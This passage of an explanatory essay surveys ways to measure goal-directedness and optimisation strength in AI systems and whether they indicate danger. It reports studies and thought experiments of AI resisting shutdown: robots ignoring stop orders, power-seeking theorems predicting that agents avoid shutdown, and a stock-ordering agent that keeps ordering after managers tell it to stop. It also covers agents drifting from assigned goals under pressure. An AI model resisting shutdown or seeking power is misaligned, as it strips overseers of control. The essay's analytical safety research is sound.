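If the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. Enlarging the class can only raise the score, so the investigator should choose the class before seeing the behaviour, as in the coin-flip example. MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in their definition and concludes that nobody can measure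 goal-directedness objectively. One reply, as with Baker's objection to baselines, is that the score is definite once the investigator has stated the goal and the random prediction.

### Separating ability from its use

The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time may have poor eyesight, or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that distinguishes the two:

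goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

The mouse scores (80 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 1 if 80% is the best its eyesight allows, and (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6 if it could have reached 100%.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a language model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Averaging 16 readings would cut the error to about 2.5%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers gave it a separate test in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated which towers it would build if it measured every block that well.

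With five blocks, a random tower averages 15 centimetres and a perfect one is 17.5 centimetres tall. If a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 but takes too few readings and reaches only 16.7, its score is its gain over the random tower divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.7/2.3, or 0.74. A less skilful model that is capable of only 16.5 and reaches it would score 1, even though its tower is lower.

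Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build the towers step by step, or to combine both with measuring. During the building tasks, the researchers replaced 20% of actions with random ones and inserted distracting Wikipedia passages into 20% of the replies the model received. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

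Most of the eight models tested did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder helped only somewhat. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these were difficult to test systematically because they often invented the environment's replies.

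The result depends on the estimate of ability in the denominator. If a model also makes little effort in the separate ability test, that estimate will be too low and its measured goal-directedness too high. Everitt and colleagues checked their main measure with a task in which a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through, and the model can either rebuild it or give up. This is a perturbation test in Flint's sense, and its results agreed with the main measure.

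### Keeping a goal under pressure

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents (language models that take a series of actions) a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals. In some tests, the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its assigned one. *Goal drift* is the agent's tendency to depart from a neutral baseline in these situations.

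Measuring drift requires a baseline without pressure, because an agent may follow its instructions imperfectly even then. Suppose an agent told to invest in low-emission companies puts 70% of its money there when under pressure to make a profit. It has drifted by 20 percentage points if it would have invested 90% without that pressure, but not at all if it would have invested 70% anyway.

All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested drifted further from their goal in settings that combined adversarial pressure with a need to adapt over a long period, though how far they drifted differed greatly between more and less capable agents. As the record of earlier actions grew longer, agents became more likely to continue its patterns, whether or not these still served the goal, and this imitation seemed to cause part of the drift.

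*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) returned to the question with newer models and a different perturbation. The models mostly resisted direct pressure, but they often adopted the drift when they took over a record of actions in which a weaker agent had already strayed from the goal. Their corrected range therefore covers direct pressure much better than inherited drift. A test of direct pressure alone would have missed this weakness, which could matter wherever one agent continues another's work.

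*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent by changing its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first. It did worse when the task became harder, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it. A harder task may exceed an agent's ability without weakening its pursuit of the goal, so the distraction is better evidence than the failures on harder tasks that the agent can correct for only a limited range of changes.

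## Judging whether a measure indicates danger

An agent that gets distracted by irrelevant cues is a weaker optimiser than one that ignores them, but that does not make it safer. A measure must meet three conditions to indicate danger. It should rank systems by the harm they could cause, and do so before the harm occurs, which rules out counting casualties. It should also give low scores to harmless systems. A rule that flags anything containing explosives fails this last condition because it flags fireworks as well as bombs.

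### Six systems compared

The table below applies the main measures to six systems. The scores in bits depend on these assumptions:

- The ball comes to rest in the lowest of 1,000 equally likely patches of the valley.
- The cap keeps half a litre of water in its bottle, where each molecule would otherwise be as likely to be outside as inside.
- The thermostat keeps a room in one of eight equally likely temperature bands.
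- The bomb destroys a street that had a one-in-a-million chance of destruction anyway.
- The lines of code start a superintelligence, and had a 1% chance of running anyway.
- The AI agent finishes a task on a computer that random commands would finish one time in a trillion.

The other columns contain rough judgements made for this comparison, not measurements or findings from the literature.

| System | Bits of optimisation | Corrected range | Difference it makes | Reach | Possible harm |
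|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | 10 | Narrow | Tiny | Metres | Very low |
| Bottle cap | 10²⁵ | None | Tiny | Centimetres | Very low |
| Thermostat | 3 | Narrow | Small | One building | Low |
| Bomb | 20 | Almost none | Large | One city | High |
| A few lines of code | 6.6 | Almost none until they run | Vast | The whole planet | Extreme |
| Capable AI agent | 40 | Wide | Depends on its task | As far as its network access extends | Low to extreme |

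The bottle cap has by far the highest score in bits because the calculation counts every molecule. If an observer recorded only whether the water had spilled, and it would spill half the time without the cap, the cap would score 1 bit. The lines of code could do the most harm, yet they score lower than the ball because bits don't measure harm.

The corrected range underrates the danger of a bomb, which one cut wire can disable. A thermostat corrects more perturbations than a bomb does, but a bomb only has to work once. The code for a superintelligence is equally fragile at first, since one mistyped character might stop it from running. Once the code runs, the corrected range of the superintelligence matters instead, and an investigator who drew the system's boundary around the code alone would miss it.

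The difference a system makes comes closest to matching the last column. However, it measures only the size of the impact, not whether anyone intended it or whether it is harmful. A city's water treatment works also makes a large difference, because people would fall ill without it. An investigator also has to predict the difference before the bomb goes off, because until then the street looks the same with or without it.

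For Wentworth, reach is what makes an agent worth caring about, which is a weaker claim than that reach measures harm. A radio signal that sets clocks across a continent has a longer reach than a bomb but is harmless. A long reach is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a system, while a short reach is reassuring because a system whose influence never leaves a sealed box can't hurt anyone outside it.

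### Resistance to being stopped

The corrected range is most informative about danger when the perturbations include people's attempts to change or stop the system. Suppose two robots each undergo 1,000 trials, and an operator orders each robot to stop in 50 of its trials. One robot obeys all 50 orders and corrects all the other perturbations. The other ignores all 50 orders but fails in 50 of the remaining trials. Both reach their target 950 times and score 0.95, but only the first is easy to stop when something goes wrong.

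The experimenter should therefore report the trials with stop orders separately and treat a high score in them as a warning. A robot might ignore a stop order only because its receiver is broken, so the experimenter could also press the off switch, cut the power and edit the goal in the robot's memory. A robot that got round all of these would be much more worrying than one that didn't receive the order.

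Editing the goal tests what Flint calls *retargetability*, whether a microscopic change can give a system a different target set without making it worse at optimising. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot take a vase to a different place, but a microscopic change generally can't make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. Someone would have to alter the genetic code in all of a tree's cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

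Easy retargeting helps operators correct a bad goal, but it also helps an intruder install one. A commenter under Flint's essay added that a system is easier to retarget through its inputs than through its outputs. For example, someone can make a heating system aim for a warmer room by turning up the dial or by making the thermometer read too low.

Flint's definition can also miss a system that resists people. Another commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep chess pieces in one position for as long as possible, and which has no further goal once someone moves them. Its target set is no smaller than its basin, so it doesn't count as an optimising system, even though it might go to great lengths to stop anyone from moving the pieces.

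### Strength across many tasks

In a comment under the essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used Flint's definition to argue that strength does matter. Shah defines a *task*, such as building a chair, as an environment together with a target set. An object solves a task if adding it to the environment creates an optimising system for that target set. The object's *performance* is how quickly the system reaches the target set and how robust the system is to perturbations. Its *generality* depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it performs on them.

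The argument is that as AI systems become more general, people will use them for more economically valuable tasks. The systems will also become more robust, and the perturbations they correct may come to include attempts to turn them off. We might end up with a system that strongly optimises for the wrong task. Shah expects this to be bad because a small error in specifying what people value can lead to an outcome they would hate.

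Shah noticed that the definitions cover too much. An accounting program and its user together form an optimising system for correct accounts, so the program counts as solving a task. He suggested requiring robustness to changes in the user's behaviour. Observed behaviour can also understate ability. Shah could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so an investigator who only watched him would conclude that he can't. An assessment of danger needs to include unused abilities, since someone may later give the system a reason to use them.

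Dovetail's wiki also connects danger with strength. *Optimization* considers agents especially dangerous because, unlike a rolling ball, they are "trying" to bring about changes. *Agents are dangerous* argues that an agent searches for ways to achieve whatever its model of the world can represent, so only that model limits what it can aim for. If it learns enough about itself, it can also aim to change its own design. It has an incentive to move closer to the design of an ideal agent, because doing so would achieve more by its current values.

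The same page says that whether an agent is dangerous depends on its capabilities and on how well its values match ours. Strength is therefore only one of two factors, though it makes an error in the goal more harmful, as the experiments with reward models showed on a small scale when the gold score fell. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail acknowledges that the case for existential risk still rests on conceptual arguments, which give little precise guidance. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to treat its statements about agents and optimisation as opinion.

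### Measuring power instead

A rival approach measures how much an agent could do, whatever it is currently doing. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, money gives people power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away.

In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. An investigator draws many possible reward functions at random. For each, V*(s) is the most that the agent could earn from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The power of the state is

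power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose the higher-reward state of two and stay there has power 2/3. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 for 99 states.

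The result depends on which goals the investigator includes. If every goal rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what happens when we shuffle the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a building with two rooms and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms. Entering the building is best in four of them, and shutting down is best in two.

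Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite models, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power takes it away from others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to the behaviour that real agents learn.

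Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems don't establish a catastrophic risk. An agent that wants to save whales or drink green tea benefits from being in a better position to achieve its goals. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI agents would disempower humanity, one would have to show that they value power enough to sacrifice such things for it.

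Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In that case, engineers could make agents safe by building a Dreamland. But if an agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, counting states doesn't show that it would avoid shutdown either.

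A further objection is that an agent pursues its own rewards, not shuffled versions of them. Four ways out of six is a probability of two thirds only if training is equally likely to produce each of the six. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and the decisions it faces. According to the paper, such results are more likely to predict the behaviour of future agents if those agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems right, since a small gain in power may not be worth the trouble, while total control would serve almost any goal.

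Most of these criticisms concern the prediction that agents will seek power, and power could still be a good measure of what an agent can do. But Dreamland is a problem for the measure too. With random rewards, a Dreamland of 99 states has a power of 0.99, although an agent there can't affect anything outside it. Someone has to decide which differences between states count, as with the idle variables that inflate a basin of attraction.

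Power satisfies the second condition for a danger indicator, because an investigator with a model of the environment can calculate it in advance. It also ranks a capable AI agent above a thermostat. But it underrates the bomb, which has no options, and it gives a high score to a hospital director with a large budget.

### Why a neutral number can't separate help from harm

Two systems can get the same scores for optimisation even if only one of them is dangerous. This would happen if two identical drones flew to the same reservoir, one carrying a water purifier and the other a poison. They would correct for the same gusts of wind, have the same reach and be able to choose between the same routes. If the two deliveries were equally unlikely without the drones, both drones would also get the same score in bits.

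The same is true of any measure that ignores what people want. Expected utility can identify the harmful drone, but only if it uses the utilities of the people who drink the water. With the poisoner's utilities, the harmful drone gets the high score.

Shah made a related argument in 2019 about *impact measures*, which are meant to keep an AI system's side effects small, like the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested. It is hard, he argued, for one measure to have all three of these properties:

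- objectivity, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values;
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe;
- usefulness, meaning that the AI system can still do useful things.

The drones show the conflict, because a limit on impact low enough to ground the one carrying poison also grounds the one carrying the purifier, and a higher limit lets both fly. To stop only the first, the measure must account for people not wanting to be poisoned, so it is no longer objective. Shah expected a strong trade-off but had not proved it. The trade-off matters less for small jobs, because a limit that grounds both drones might still let a robot tidy a room.

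Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that disasters would stand out by their size. He thought AI would more likely make the world change faster and faster until people no longer understood or controlled where it was going. They would then need AI to help them cope, which would itself require large changes. A limit on impact would block that help and might not prevent people from losing understanding and control. He accepted that such a limit would make sense if everyone had decided not to transform the world with AI and was mainly worried about doing so by accident.

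### Limiting strength on purpose

Some researchers would restrict strong optimisation even without a reliable indicator of danger. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) begin with three errors that training always leaves: a model of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly, its training data are only a sample, and the search for the best settings stops before it is complete. The trained model therefore never fully meets its objective, which only approximates what the developers intended.

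Under strong optimisation, gaps like these can make the result worse by the developers' own standards. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know beforehand where this decline begins, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation.

It is uncontroversial that the errors exist, but the main question is whether they are the harmful kind. Maier and colleagues consider harmful errors the plausible default, while Kwa and colleagues proved that under some conditions true quality keeps rising instead. A limit on optimisation also needs a unit, and KL divergence is a poor one if rewards are heavy-tailed.

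A more concrete proposal, the *quantiliser*, starts from a distribution of plans, such as those people might carry out, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1/1,000, the KL divergence of its choices from the original distribution is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

The limit guarantees a bound on the risk of disaster, because the quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely as people to choose any given plan. If q is 0.001 and people's plans would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser's would do so at most one time in 1,000. A system that always takes the top-ranked plan has no such guarantee, since that plan may rank first because of an error in the estimate.

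A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, sets q according to how reliable the estimates are. In its example with 40 possible plans, q falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as the estimates improve, which raises the optimisation from less than 1 bit to nearly 6. The proposal acknowledges that the guarantee offers little assurance in situations unlike any in the training data, and that a quantiliser might build a successor without the limit. Developers may also be tempted to bypass a limit that makes their system less capable. A commenter on Flint's essay raised a different objection, that the result depends on how one divides the world into states.

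Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* suggests restricting where a system optimises rather than how strongly. Engineers handle dangerous amounts of electrical energy because they know how to keep it inside wires, and Dovetail hopes that optimisation could be contained in the same way. A chess program can be unbeatable and harmless as long as its optimisation stays within the game. A commenter on LessWrong thought that an AI system for producing scientific results could, in principle, be more like the chess program than like a system that pursues effects in the real world.

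This is still a hypothesis. Dovetail notes that some systems may stay within their domain only temporarily. Under its account of agents, a chess agent that learned about its operators could also start to include them in its plans. To check whether a system has stayed within its domain, an experimenter would have to measure its reach by looking for effects outside that domain.

### What to ask of a claim

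Suppose a company announces that its AI agent for ordering stock is a "strong optimiser". Before accepting or worrying about the claim, a reader should ask for five things:

- **Target:** which outcomes count as success, such as having every product on the shelves, and whether the company chose them before the tests.
- **Perturbations:** what went wrong during the tests, with separate results for late deliveries, false data and managers' orders to stop.
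- **Baseline:** what would have happened with the old software, or with staff doing the ordering.
- **Time span:** how long each run lasted, and whether it was the same for every system in the comparison.
- **Reach:** how far beyond the shop the experimenters looked for effects, for example on suppliers or rival shops, and how many runs they used.

If the company reports full shelves in 188 of 200 month-long runs, compared with 120 of 200 for the old software, the agent is good at its job. If it also reports that the agent kept ordering in 45 of the 50 runs in which a manager told it to stop, the reader has reason to worry.
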